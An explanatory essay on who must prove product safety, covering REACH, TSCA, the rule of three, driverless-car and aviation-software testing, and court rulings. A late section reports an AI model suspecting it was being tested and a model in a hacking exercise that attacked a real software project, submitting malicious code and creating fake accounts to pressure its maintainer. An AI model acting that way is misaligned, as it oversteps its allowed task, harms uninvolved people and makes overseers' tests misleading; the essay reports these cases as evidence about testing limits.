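| Authorization, for substances of very high concern | Company | Adequate control of the risk, or benefits that outweigh it and no suitable alternative | Off sale once the Commission refuses |

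Article 5 of REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, covers registration and has the heading "No data, no market". A company that makes or imports at least one tonne of a substance a year has to register it, and the required information increases at 10, 100 and 1,000 tonnes. Polymers, which include plastics, are exempt. Registration shifts only the burden of producing evidence. If a company's studies leave it unclear whether a new solvent harms tadpoles, the company can still register and sell the solvent.

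To restrict the solvent, the authorities need a dossier showing that action is necessary, and then expert opinions on the risk and on the social and economic effects. Britain kept this structure in its own version of the regulation after leaving the EU, with a government minister in the Commission's place. A shorter procedure applies to consumer products containing substances that officials have already classified as causing cancer, genetic mutations or reproductive harm. EU Chemicals Platform's *European Commission unveils revised REACH restrictions roadmap* (2026) counts 11 restrictions adopted since 2022 and six more in the final stages.

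Authorization comes closest to fully reversing the burden of proof. When the EU lists a substance as requiring authorization, companies need permission to use it after a set date. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Commission v Sweden* (2021) concerned two lead-based pigments for products such as steel bridges, cranes and yellow road markings. Both can cause cancer and harm reproduction. A Dutch company, DCC Maastricht, applied in 2013 to keep selling them for six uses. The Commission agreed in 2016, on condition that no alternative would perform well enough, and told the company's customers to send proof the following year that they needed the pigments. Sweden sued the Commission over this decision.

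The judges held that the applicant must show that no suitable alternative exists, leaving no more than negligible doubt, and that the Commission must otherwise refuse permission. But the Commission had allowed the pigments while still unsure and had asked for part of the proof afterwards. The judges also held that an alternative need not perform exactly as well, since requiring this would prevent companies from replacing many dangerous substances.

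Annulling DCC Maastricht's permission outright would have helped the company, because REACH lets existing uses continue while an application is pending. The company would have escaped the Commission's limits of 2,100 tonnes a year for one pigment and 900 for the other. The court therefore left the unlawful decision in force until the Commission could make a new one. Although the company bore the burden of proof and failed to meet it, its pigments were still legal almost six years after the 2015 deadline.

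### Missing data and the abandoned revision

Registration is only useful if the dossiers contain the required data. The Food Packaging Forum reports an older study by two German government agencies, which found that only 31 percent of high-volume chemicals had compliant dossiers. ChemLinked's *ECHA updates REACH evaluation statistics in 2025* (2026) gives more recent figures from the European Chemicals Agency, which runs the system. By the end of 2025, the agency had checked over 30 percent of the substances that companies had registered before 2019 in volumes of at least 100 tonnes a year. In 2025 it carried out 214 checks covering 196 substances. It also examined 13 dossiers from companies that had opted out of submitting data jointly, and almost all were deficient.

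This evidence does not show what share of all current dossiers is deficient. The German figure is several years old, the agency looks for dossiers that are likely to have gaps, and companies that opt out of joint submissions may be unusual. Most companies also supplied the missing information when the agency asked for it. But SpecialChem's *ECHA report highlights shift toward substance evaluation under REACH and CLP* (2026) recounts that a 2026 report by the agency still lists data quality among the system's problems, along with companies' failure to update their registrations promptly.

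The EU had planned to deal with this by revising REACH. According to a 2026 document from the Council of the European Union, the revision was supposed to improve the dossiers' compliance and simplify authorization and restriction. The Commission's internal review board rejected a first version in September 2025. National Law Review's *Commission Officially Sets Aside Plans for a Full Revision of REACH* (2026) reports that Commissioner Jessika Roswall announced on April 27, 2026, that there would be no proposal because companies needed legal certainty. Industry groups welcomed the decision. The original law remains in force with the gaps the revision was meant to close.

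### The American law of 1976

The US Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 (TSCA) left most of the burden of proof with the EPA. Bergeson and Engler (2026), in *TSCA Chemical Safety*, count more than 62,000 chemicals already in use that the law allowed to stay on the market. Companies had to notify the EPA before making a new chemical, but the agency did not have to reach any conclusion about it. If the EPA did nothing within the review period, normally 90 days, production could begin.

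Before the EPA could order tests of an existing chemical, it had to find that the chemical might pose a risk. According to *What the New TSCA Has Accomplished*, that finding often required the same information the agency was trying to get. The requirement therefore favored companies whose chemicals nobody had studied.

The EPA had plenty of information about asbestos. It began work on a rule in 1979, reviewed more than 100 studies, and in 1989 issued a staged ban on almost all asbestos products. It estimated that the ban would save 148 or 202 lives, depending on how one counts future benefits, and cost $450 million to $800 million. In *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit overturned the ban, although the judges accepted that asbestos dust can cause lung cancer and other fatal diseases.

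The law required the EPA to use the "least burdensome" measure that would give adequate protection. The agency had compared a ban only with no further regulation. The judges held that it should have calculated the costs and benefits of each option, starting with the mildest, and that it could impose a ban only if no milder measure would give adequate protection. A stricter measure therefore needed stronger justification, even when the danger was the same.

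The judges also criticized the EPA's analysis. The agency had counted lives saved only until the year 2000, although a 20-year-old who started work in 1991 would be at risk for decades after that. It then cited the uncounted lives to defend the most expensive parts of the rule, such as a ban on asbestos pipe that would cost $43 million to $76 million for each life the agency did count. It had also refused to assess the likely substitutes, some of which were known carcinogens. The EPA replied that companies could apply for a waiver if no good substitute appeared. The judges answered that a waiver would put the burden of proof on the company, so the EPA could not use it to reduce its own burden.

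Some of these criticisms were right, especially the one about substitutes. But the EPA had spent ten years on one of the best-documented carcinogens in the world, and the court wanted further calculations for many separate products. No agency could do that for thousands of chemicals. Rothschild (2024) writes that the EPA never again tried to ban a chemical under the law as it then stood.

### The 2016 amendment and its critics

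In 2016 Congress amended the law, dropping the requirement to choose the least burdensome measure for existing chemicals. According to McLean (2025), the main changes include a duty to act on these chemicals and a smaller role for costs.

The rules for new chemicals changed more. Before 2016, a new chemical could enter the market if the EPA did not respond. Under the amended statute, a company may start production without restrictions only after the EPA finds that the chemical is "not likely to present an unreasonable risk" (govinfo, *Title 15—Commerce and Trade § 2604*). If the agency lacks enough information, it must issue an order that bans or limits the chemical, as the Environmental Defense Fund (2020) explains in a legal brief. If the EPA misses its deadline, it must refund the company's fee, but the company still has to wait.

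Under the amended American law, doubt counts against a new chemical, whereas REACH registration lets a company sell if its data are inconclusive. But the American law, unlike REACH, doesn't require every company to submit a basic set of tests, so the EPA often has to estimate a chemical's toxicity from similar molecules.

Manufacturers complain that reviews take much longer than 90 days. In March 2026 Richard Engler, testifying for an industry coalition, told a Senate committee that the law doesn't make clear how certain the EPA must be before it clears a chemical (*Written Testimony of Richard E. Engler, Ph.D*, 2026). His complaint is fair, since the law's "not likely" could mean a 40 percent chance of danger or a 1 percent chance. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Discussion Draft of Legislation to Modernize the Toxic Substances Control Act* (2026) would have let the EPA find that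 a new chemical presents an unreasonable risk only if the risk was "more likely than not" to occur. By the threshold formula, that would be the right standard only if a missed danger were no worse than a needless restriction. Congress has since postponed the amendments, according to National Law Review's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA's TSCA Fee Authority* (2026).

The EPA still has to justify restrictions on existing chemicals, and judges can be as demanding as they were in 1991. On September 15, 2026, the Fifth Circuit, which issued the 1991 asbestos ruling, unanimously struck down a 2024 rule that would have ended most uses of methylene chloride, a solvent in paint strippers. Mondaq's *Fifth Circuit Vacates EPA's TSCA Risk Management Rule For Methylene Chloride* quotes the ruling that the law does not authorize "anything like a precautionary or lowest possible risk principle". The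 judges held that the EPA must assess each use of a chemical separately and consider workers' protective equipment. They also objected that the EPA had relied on a single study of 12 people to set a limit of 16 parts per million for brief exposure, when the federal workplace limit was 125. National Law Review's *TSCA Upheaval* (2026) warns that the decision could disrupt the EPA's work on other chemicals as much as the asbestos ruling did.

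### Why the producer should pay for the tests

The usual argument for reversing the burden of proof is that the producer knows the product best, has the money to test it, and profits from selling it. The producer knows what impurities the product contains and often how customers use it, though not always where it ends up. If the producer pays for the tests, its owners and customers bear the cost instead of taxpayers who may never use the product.

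The profit also affects whether anyone looks for a danger at all. Suppose a solvent will earn its maker $20 million, has a 10 percent chance of being dangerous, and could be cleared or condemned by a $2 million study. If the solvent is on sale until the EPA proves it dangerous, the study can only hurt the company. A clean result leaves sales unchanged and a bad one ends them, so in millions of dollars the study costs the company, on average,

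2 + (0.1 × 20) = 4

If the solvent stays off the market until a study clears it, commissioning the study is worth

(0.9 × 20) − 2 = 16

A company that must show a product is safe before selling it is eager to pay for a study it would otherwise be less willing to fund. The public also gains from the better evidence. Fear of lawsuits gives a company some reason to test even without this requirement, but not much if the harm takes decades to appear and victims can't trace it to the product.

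This is also the best argument for going beyond a duty to supply data. A company that may sell its product whatever the data show has little reason to do a good study, and the deficient REACH dossiers are what one would expect from such a rule. If doubt keeps the product off the market, the company has a reason to resolve it, but this works only when a study can settle the question.

### Older products, small firms and self-testing

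Approval regimes are usually stricter with new products than with old ones. The 62,000 chemicals that TSCA left on the market are the largest example. According to the British Health and Safety Executive's *Information on evaluation activity in 2025 (Article 54 reporting)*, most registrations taken over from the EU system still contain little data because of transitional rules, so regulators have concentrated their checks on new substances. A company with a safer solvent may have to spend $2 million before it can compete with a worse one that nobody has tested. Pesticide regulation had the same problem, known as the Delaney paradox.

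Governments can reduce this favoritism by setting a deadline for producers to show that old products are safe. REACH did so for existing chemicals, starting with those made in the largest volumes, and the 15-year reviews of American pesticides do something similar. Governments have good reason not to remove every untested product at once, since some keep food fresh or water clean. Long use is also some evidence of safety, but only if someone has been looking for harm. People used asbestos for decades before governments acted on the lung disease it caused.

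A solvent with a 90 percent chance of passing a $2 million study has to earn more than about $2.2 million to be worth testing. One that would earn $1 million will never reach the market, however safe it is. A small company may be unable to borrow the money for the study even if the product would repay it. Similarly, manufacturers have little reason to pay for trials of a cheap drug whose patent has expired, even if it might work against another disease.

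REACH reduces the cost of testing by requiring less information about chemicals made in small amounts and by having companies submit data jointly. The lower requirements leave regulators knowing little about low-volume chemicals, some of which may be very toxic. Sharing data seems the better solution, because ten companies that sell the same solvent need only one study. Governments can pay for tests of products that are useful but unprofitable.

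The most serious objection is that a company which tests its own product wants it to pass. It can choose a favorable laboratory or a strain of rat that rarely gets tumors, and the makers of leaded gasoline showed how an industry can misuse a near monopoly on research. Regulators can limit this by prescribing the test methods and examining the raw data, as the FDA does with drug trials. They could also charge the company for the study and choose the laboratory themselves, which would keep the burden of producing evidence on the company but remove much of its control over the result. Even without that reform, required self-testing gives regulators a study they can check for bias. When testing isn't required, there may be no study at all. Rothschild writes that the vast majority of the chemicals in American commerce have never been tested for safety.

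## Why long-term safety often cannot be demonstrated

For many claims about long-term safety, no affordable study can settle the doubt that keeps a product off the market, often because the failure in question is rare.

### Rare failures and the rule of three

Suppose a product fails with probability *p* each time someone uses it. The chance that it gets through *n* uses without failing is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A tester who has seen no failures wants to know how large *p* could still be. By convention, she rules out any value that would have given her a clean record less than 5 percent of the time, so the limit is where

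(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

*n* ≈ 3/*p*

To show that a drug causes a fatal reaction in fewer than one patient in 1,000, a company has to give it to 3,000 patients without a single one. To rule out a rate of one in 100,000, it needs 300,000. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The swine flu vaccinations of 1976 were followed by roughly one extra case of Guillain-Barré per 100,000 people vaccinated, so no trial of ordinary size could have found the problem.

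The rule also describes the best case, in which no failure occurs during the test. If one does, the tester needs about 4.7/*p* uses to support the same claim. If people also get the disease without the drug, as they do with Guillain-Barré, she needs a comparison group and many more patients.

Danger can be much easier to show than safety. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in simulation and on a track at the University of Michigan. It had 6 of the 14 driving skills they looked for and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as an average human driver. A system that crashes this often can be rejected without millions of miles of testing.

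### Driverless cars before and after deployment

A good driverless car is another matter. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the American research organization RAND, worked out how far such cars would have to drive to prove themselves. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so by the rule of three a fleet would need 275 million miles without a death to show that it was no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years. One death along the way would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Other claims need even more driving:

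| What the company wants to show, with 95 percent confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than human drivers', with no failures in the test | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 3.9 million miles (2 months) |
| The car's own rate, to within 20 percent | 8.8 billion miles (400 years) | 125 million miles (5.7 years) |
| Rate 20 percent lower than human drivers' | 11 billion miles (500 years) | 161 million miles (7.3 years) |

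The closer a driverless car's death rate is to that of human drivers, the more miles it takes to detect the difference. Detecting a 5 percent improvement would take 215 billion miles. Differences this hard to detect can still matter, because Americans drive about 3 trillion miles a year. If driverless cars did all that driving, a 20 percent difference in the death rate would change the number of deaths by about 6,500 a year. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not "drive their way to safety" and would need other methods as well.

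Ten years later, these figures can be compared with Waymo's record. Waymo, a sister company of Google, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, and by the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. The company reports 82 percent fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. For crashes with a serious injury or a death, the reduction is 95 percent (about 3 crashes instead of 58), and both reductions are too large to be due to chance.

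Waymo's record is still inconclusive on deaths alone. Its 271 million miles are close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million, but that figure applies only if nobody dies. Human drivers would have had only about three deaths over that distance at the national rate, which is too few for a useful comparison. Waymo says it hasn't driven far enough to compare fatal crashes, and its published figures combine them with serious injuries.

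The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, checked an earlier part of the record. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that over about 50 million driverless miles, the cars had 68 percent fewer crashes of the kind people report to the police than human drivers did, and 81 percent fewer crashes with injuries. In Austin they had 4 percent more crashes, though the sample there was small. The institute could check only Waymo, because its competitors don't publish their mileage.

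Jacobs points out in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* that the human average includes drunk and exhausted drivers, and that half of Waymo's crashes happened on streets with speed limits under 25 miles per hour, compared with 8 percent of human drivers' crashes. Crashes on slower streets are milder. A fairer comparison might well shrink Waymo's advantage, but the current one would have to be off by a factor of five to erase an 81 percent reduction. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* also supports the company's figures. In 48 of the 78 crashes it reviewed, all serious enough to cause an injury or set off an airbag, another vehicle had hit the Waymo from behind.

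Much of this proof came from deployment. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarizes a study that had already found 80 percent fewer injury crashes after 7.1 million driverless miles. A law requiring proof about injuries before the first paying passenger would have been expensive but possible to satisfy. If the law had required proof about deaths, Waymo would still be waiting for permission, and there would be much less evidence about injuries. However, passengers and pedestrians bore the risk while the evidence accumulated. That was tolerable because Waymo started in a few places, crashes happen one at a time, and the company could have taken the cars off the road.

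Waiting for proof of safety can also lead to deaths. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes a model by Kalra and her colleague David Groves. In one scenario, Americans can buy driverless cars in 2020 that are 10 percent safer than the average driver, and by 2035 the cars are 90 percent safer. In another, regulators hold the cars back until 2040, when they are nearly perfect. By 2070, early introduction has saved 1.1 million lives and late introduction 580,000. Early introduction saved more lives in the long run in all 500 scenarios the researchers ran.

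The model assumes that cars improve faster when more of them are on the road, which favors an early start. Kalra also warned that a public backlash after one bad crash could halt the industry and lead to more deaths than a delay would. (Her husband was running a robotics company that developed autonomous vehicles at the time, though RAND says that neither he nor his employers influenced the work.) But the bigger difficulty is that, by her own earlier formula, a fleet would need to drive about 51 billion miles to show that its death rate was 10 percent lower. A regulator who allowed the cars at that level of safety would be relying on a belief that nobody could have verified.

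### One failure in a billion hours

Aviation regulators faced this problem decades earlier. Some software in a passenger aircraft can cause a crash if it fails, and the usual target for such systems is no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the rule of three, testers would have to run the software for 3 billion hours without a failure, which would take one computer about 340,000 years. Butler and Finelli, working at a NASA research center, concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that statistical methods can't establish reliability at this level.

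Testing 340,000 computers at once could finish the job in a year, but they would have to receive the inputs that real flights produce, in realistic proportions. Testers may not think to include the combination of weather, broken sensors and pilot error that brings down a plane.

Engineers can also have two teams write the program separately and run both versions. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and the failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. Butler and Finelli doubt that the failures are independent, because programmers tend to make mistakes in the same difficult places. If just 1 percent of each version's failures also affect the other, the pair will fail about once in 10 million hours, a hundred times more often than the target allows. Testing the pair for shared failures this rare would again take too long.

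Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, observe that software in the most critical roles usually comes without a rigorous demonstration that it is reliable enough. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes a safety standard that gives no guidance on certain methods of predicting software reliability because none had produced trustworthy results. Certifiers look instead at how the developers worked, including how they wrote the requirements and checked the code. Passengers therefore fly every day on planes whose software has never met the burden of proof implied by its own target. Meeting it would take 3 billion flight hours, which a fleet of 10,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need a century to log.

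### Harm that takes decades to appear

Spending more can shorten a test for rare failures, but not the wait for harm that develops slowly. A fleet of 1,000 cars covers the same distance ten times as fast as a fleet of 100. But if a chemical causes cancer after 20 years, even a study of a million people will find nothing in the first 19.

Mobile phones, which Hansen and Tickner left unsettled, are a familiar example. In 2000, most users had owned a phone for only a few years, so no amount of funding could have produced evidence about more than ten years of use. Researchers can now study the many people who have used one for over 25 years. But very few people have never used one, which makes comparison harder, and a 25-year study would partly measure the effects of 1990s phones and networks that are mostly gone.

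A patent on a new medicine normally lasts 20 years from the application, so if a company had to exclude harms that appear after 20 years, the patent would expire before the company could start selling the drug, and competitors could then copy it.

Researchers can get results sooner by giving high doses to short-lived animals. A cancer study in rats takes about two years. But such a study can produce a false positive, as with saccharin and Red No. 3, or miss a hazard that affects only people.

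Even extensive research seldom leads to a substance being declared safe. The International Agency for Research on Cancer, part of the World Health Organization, sorts substances and other exposures by the strength of the evidence that they can cause cancer. Of the roughly 1,000 it had reviewed, it classed only caprolactam, a raw material for nylon, as "probably not carcinogenic". In 2019 the agency abolished that class and moved caprolactam to "not classifiable", where about half of the others already were.

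The rest are not necessarily dangerous. The agency mostly reviews substances already under suspicion, and it asks whether a substance can cause cancer at all, not whether ordinary amounts do. But a law that required companies to obtain a verdict of "probably not carcinogenic" before selling anything would have allowed one chemical in half a century.

### When the safety argument may be wrong

If a catastrophe has never happened, there are no cases from which to estimate its probability, and waiting for the first one is unacceptable. The evidence for safety is then an argument, usually based on a scientific theory and a calculation. Before physicists switched on the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, some people feared that it might create a black hole that would swallow the earth. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that one physicist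 involved spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰, which is a decimal point followed by 39 zeros and a one.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why nobody should take such a number at face value. It gives the probability of disaster if the argument is sound, and the argument might contain a mistake. Let *X* be the catastrophe and *A* the event that the argument is sound. Then

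P(*X*) = P(*X*|*A*) P(*A*) + P(*X*|not *A*) P(not *A*)

Suppose a report estimates a risk at one in a billion, but a reader thinks there is a one in 1,000 chance that the report is flawed, and that the risk would be one in 1,000 if it is. The possibility that the report is sound contributes about one in a billion to the reader's estimate, and the possibility that it is flawed contributes 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure. Lowering the report's estimate to 10⁻⁴⁰ would make practically no difference, because almost all of the total comes from the chance of a flaw.

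An estimate of 1 in 1,000 for the chance of a flaw is, if anything, too low. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in the leading journals. Hospital staff get the dose wrong in 1 to 2 percent of cases. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one program used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

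Ord and colleagues suggest judging an argument by asking whether the theory is adequate, whether the model applies it properly, and whether the calculation is right. Suppose the theory has a 99.9 percent chance of being adequate, the model a 99 percent chance of applying it properly, and the calculation a 99.9 percent chance of being right. The chance that all three hold is the product, 98.8 percent, which leaves a 1.2 percent chance of a flaw, mostly from the model.

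A mistake in the argument could raise the risk far more than it could lower it, because one in a billion is already close to zero. Reassurance is still possible under the formula, even though every argument can be flawed, because a second argument can lower the total risk. If it is independent of the first and equally reliable, the chance that both fail is one in a million, and the total risk falls back to about two in a billion. The collider's defenders had such an argument. Cosmic rays with more energy than the machine can produce have been hitting the earth and other bodies for billions of years, and those bodies are still there.

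The least well-supported figure in the example is the other 1 in 1,000, the risk of disaster if the argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues chose it for illustration and say that this risk is generally even harder to estimate than the chance of a flaw. Bad arguments for true conclusions are common. An arithmetic mistake in a chemist's proof that blue paint cannot destroy the world would not mean that the paint has a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing so. The formula therefore raises the estimate only to the extent that there is independent reason to think the disaster possible, which is the minimum plausibility condition. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a paper about the risks of AI, considers the related worry that taking tiny probabilities seriously would forbid almost everything. It replies that this worry is irrelevant to AI, where the probabilities of disaster that people claim are far from tiny.

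A law that puts the burden of proof on a company could require it to show that its risk of causing a catastrophe is below one in a billion. No single argument could show this, because the chance that someone made a mistake in the argument is higher than that.

### Systems that change after the test

The old studies of saccharin still apply because the substance is the same one that rats ate in 1977, whereas software changes all the time. Waymo's 271.3 million miles combine many versions of its program, since each version alone has too few miles. At, say, five million miles a week, a new version would need more than a year without a death to reach 275 million miles, and Waymo would probably have replaced it by then. The company therefore evaluates each version before release and uses the road data to check that its evaluations work.

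General-purpose AI models are harder to test than cars. A drug company seeks approval for particular doses and diseases, but people ask an AI model for almost anything and connect it to e-mail accounts, databases and other software that its testers never tried. The rule of three holds only if the tests are a fair sample of later use, and nobody can ensure that without knowing what the later use will be.

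An AI model may also recognize that it is being tested. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* describes the developer Anthropic's finding that one of its models privately considered that it might be under test in about 29 percent of the transcripts from the main set of behavior tests. The model did so more often in the scenarios that matter most for control, such as those about resisting shutdown. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, a clean test record is weak evidence of how it behaves outside tests.

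The opposite mistake can also happen. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, gave a later Anthropic model, Mythos 5, a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The testers had left the model's internet access on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of the 43 runs the model acted outside the exercise and affected real people and organizations. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes the worst case, in which the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the person in charge into accepting it, though the attack did no harm.

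Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, then recreated the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when the researchers asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Telling it that the target was a real person unconnected with the test did not lower the attack rate, according to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. Anthropic ran its own replays from one point in the transcript. Mythos 5 attacked in 83 percent of them, and three other models attacked in 0 to 13 percent, according to Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*.

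Järviniemi and colleagues advise developers against dismissing bad behavior in a test on the grounds that the model thought nothing was real. The incident supports this advice, since a model that mistakes real people for part of a test may treat them as it treats simulated people.

Anthropic's usual safeguards against hacking were off and the task was to break into something, so the 9 runs in 43 can't be used to estimate how often the model would misbehave for ordinary customers. Even 43 clean runs would have ruled out only failure rates above about 7 percent, by the exact form of the rule of three.

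The Institute for Security and Technology concludes that testing before release can't be the main means of control, and recommends releasing models in stages and monitoring them in use. Kalra and Paddock recommended much the same for cars, with pilot studies and rules that change as evidence comes in. This approach depends on early failures being small. Copies of an AI model share the same flaws, so if people are running millions of copies, a flaw may show up in many places at once.

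### What can replace counting

Engineers calculate whether a bridge will stand from the strength of steel and the load of traffic, rather than building 3,000 bridges to find out. A message on a system-safety mailing list, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, uses this comparison to criticize Kalra and Paddock's calculation for treating mileage as the only thing known about a car. Developers would take precautions that give them some confidence in the car before testing, and the test miles add to that confidence.

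Prior knowledge can greatly reduce the testing needed. Suppose engineers are 90 percent sure that their car has a tenth of the human death rate, and think there is a 10 percent chance that a hidden defect gives it ten times the human rate. After 30 million miles without a death, the chance of the defect falls to 0.4 percent. That is about a ninth of the miles that the rule of three requires. If they had started at 50 percent, the chance would still be about 4 percent, so the result depends heavily on what they knew at the start. The message acknowledges this and says that strong claims remain hard to prove. The example also leaves out the possibility that the car is slightly worse than a human driver, which 30 million miles of testing could not detect.

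Understanding a mechanism can sometimes answer a safety question that counting cases can't. Once scientists learned how saccharin caused tumors in rats, they became confident that the effect did not apply to people. Waymo took a similar approach by reconstructing real fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver.

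But human drivers had caused the crashes in that study. In October 2025 a routing error sent a Waymo onto a freeway near San Francisco that it was not supposed to use, where it stopped in the right lane in the rain. A car swerving around it hit a pickup truck, which went through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. A reconstruction of crashes caused by human drivers would be unlikely to include one like this. An argument for safety based on an understanding of the mechanism could also be wrong.

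Another reply is that nobody should ask for absolute safety. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) assumes that no system can be dependable in all respects and under all conditions, so a useful claim has to state exactly what it covers. For example, a driverless car can't be proved "safe", but it can be proved to have fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the surface streets of Phoenix, and Waymo's data support that claim.

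Testing works well when a failure does limited damage, but less well as the damage grows. If each use of a product brings a benefit *B* and a failure does harm *L*, using it is worthwhile only if the chance of failure is below *B*/*L*. By the rule of three, showing this takes about 3*L*/*B* trials without a failure. A failure that is ten times as bad therefore requires ten times as much testing, and testers can't run any trials if a failure would kill everyone.

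Formal proof does not rely on trials. For some programs, mathematicians can prove that the code meets its specification for every possible input, including those no tester would think of. But the proof is only as good as the specification. If nobody had written down which units the Mars spacecraft's programs should exchange, engineers could have proved each program correct and still lost the spacecraft. A specification for a car's software would have to define mathematically what a pedestrian looks like to a camera at dusk.

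### Two readings of an impossible proof

If nobody can demonstrate what a law requires, one could conclude that the law requires too much. Lawyers call such a burden *probatio diabolica*, or the devil's proof. Medieval jurists applied the term to the ownership of property. To prove he owned a field, a man had to show that the seller had owned it, and the person before the seller, and so on back to a first owner whom nobody could trace. Legal systems got around this by treating long, undisturbed possession, which people could prove, as ownership.

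On this reading, people who want a company to prove that its product will cause no harm over the next fifty years should either defend the rule as a ban, and accept the drawbacks of a ban, or ask for evidence a company can supply. Applied consistently, the demand would also rule out the alternatives. If a regulator refuses a new wood preservative because nobody can be sure of its effects in fifty years, she has the same reason to refuse the next one.

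The other conclusion is that the activity should not go ahead. A product doesn't become safer because its safety is hard to prove, and the people exposed to the risk didn't create the difficulty. If engineers can't tell whether a dam will hold, nobody thinks the difficulty of the calculation entitles the owner to fill the reservoir. Taleb and colleagues apply this reasoning to any risk of worldwide ruin.

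Sometimes the designers can avoid the choice. Ladkin (2005) advises engineers to give up claims of extremely low failure rates that they can't demonstrate. Dropping the claim alone leaves passengers with the same unknown risk, but the engineers could also add a simple mechanical backup that lets the pilots land when the computer fails. If the backup works 999 times in 1,000, the software can fail once in a million hours and the aircraft still meets the target. Demonstrating that failure rate for the software takes 3 million hours of testing, which 1,000 computers can finish in about four months. The calculation assumes that the computer and the backup don't fail for the same reason, which is more plausible if the backup is a steel cable than if it is a second program.

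Where no such redesign is possible, harmless and dangerous products lack proof of safety equally, so the lack of proof doesn't show which kind a product is. The decision must depend on how bad the harm could be, given what is known, and on whether anyone could stop it once it began. Driverless taxis did well on both counts. A machine that might destroy the earth would fail on both, so people who want to run it need good independent arguments beforehand.

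If a product causes cancers that first appear after 20 years, everyone who used it in the meantime has already been exposed, and withdrawing it doesn't help them. A regulator could restrict sales to 10,000 volunteers for those 20 years. This would limit the harm and produce the evidence, but it would also keep a product that is probably harmless, and perhaps very useful, from everyone else.

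## How far courts let precaution shift the burden, and ways to shift part of it

Whether a company has to prove its product safe usually depends on a statute, such as the one for drugs. When no statute settles the matter, courts have mostly rejected the argument, sometimes made by governments and campaigners, that the precautionary principle reverses the burden of proof by itself.

The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) takes a similar position. The Commission accepts that laws requiring approval before sale reverse the burden, because they treat a drug or a pesticide as dangerous until the company has done the scientific work to show otherwise. For other products, officials may place the burden on the producer or importer as part of a particular precautionary measure, but this "cannot be made a general rule". In such cases, the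 Commission wants to give companies with a commercial interest in the product a chance to pay for the missing research. That is a reason to shift the burden of producing evidence, but it doesn't settle who should lose if the research is inconclusive.

### Pulp mills, nuclear tests and the climate

Uruguay approved two pulp mills on the river it shares with Argentina, which feared pollution. In the International Court of Justice's *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay (Argentina v. Uruguay)* (2010), Argentina argued that the river's treaty took a precautionary approach, so Uruguay should have to prove the mills harmless, or at least bear the burden equally. The Court rejected both arguments, holding that whoever asserts a fact must establish it. It said a precautionary approach might help judges interpret the treaty but did not operate as "a reversal of the burden of proof".

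The Court still expected Uruguay to provide any evidence in its possession that could help resolve the dispute. It also held that international law may now require a country to assess an industrial project's environmental effects in advance if the project could seriously harm a neighbor. Uruguay therefore bore part of the burden of producing evidence, while the burden of persuasion stayed with Argentina. The Court found that Uruguay had failed to inform Argentina properly before approving the mills, but that the evidence did not establish harmful pollution.

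One of the Court's judges had wanted to go further fifteen years earlier. In 1995 France announced new nuclear tests beneath Pacific atolls, and New Zealand tried to reopen its 1973 case against French testing. The majority refused because that case concerned atmospheric tests. Judge Christopher Weeramantry dissented. In a passage quoted by Kandala (2024) in *Contemporary International Environmental Law*, he said that the evidence a complaining country needs may "largely be in the hands of the party" causing or threatening the damage, and that environmental law had developed the precautionary principle to deal with this difficulty.

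Weeramantry was right about the difficulty, since France knew far more than New Zealand about what its tests did to the atolls. But this imbalance supports a duty to disclose evidence better than it supports a full reversal of the burden. Even if France had handed over all its data, the data might still have been inconclusive. The cooperation that the Court later expected from Uruguay would solve much of the problem, provided that judges count it against a country when it withholds what it knows.

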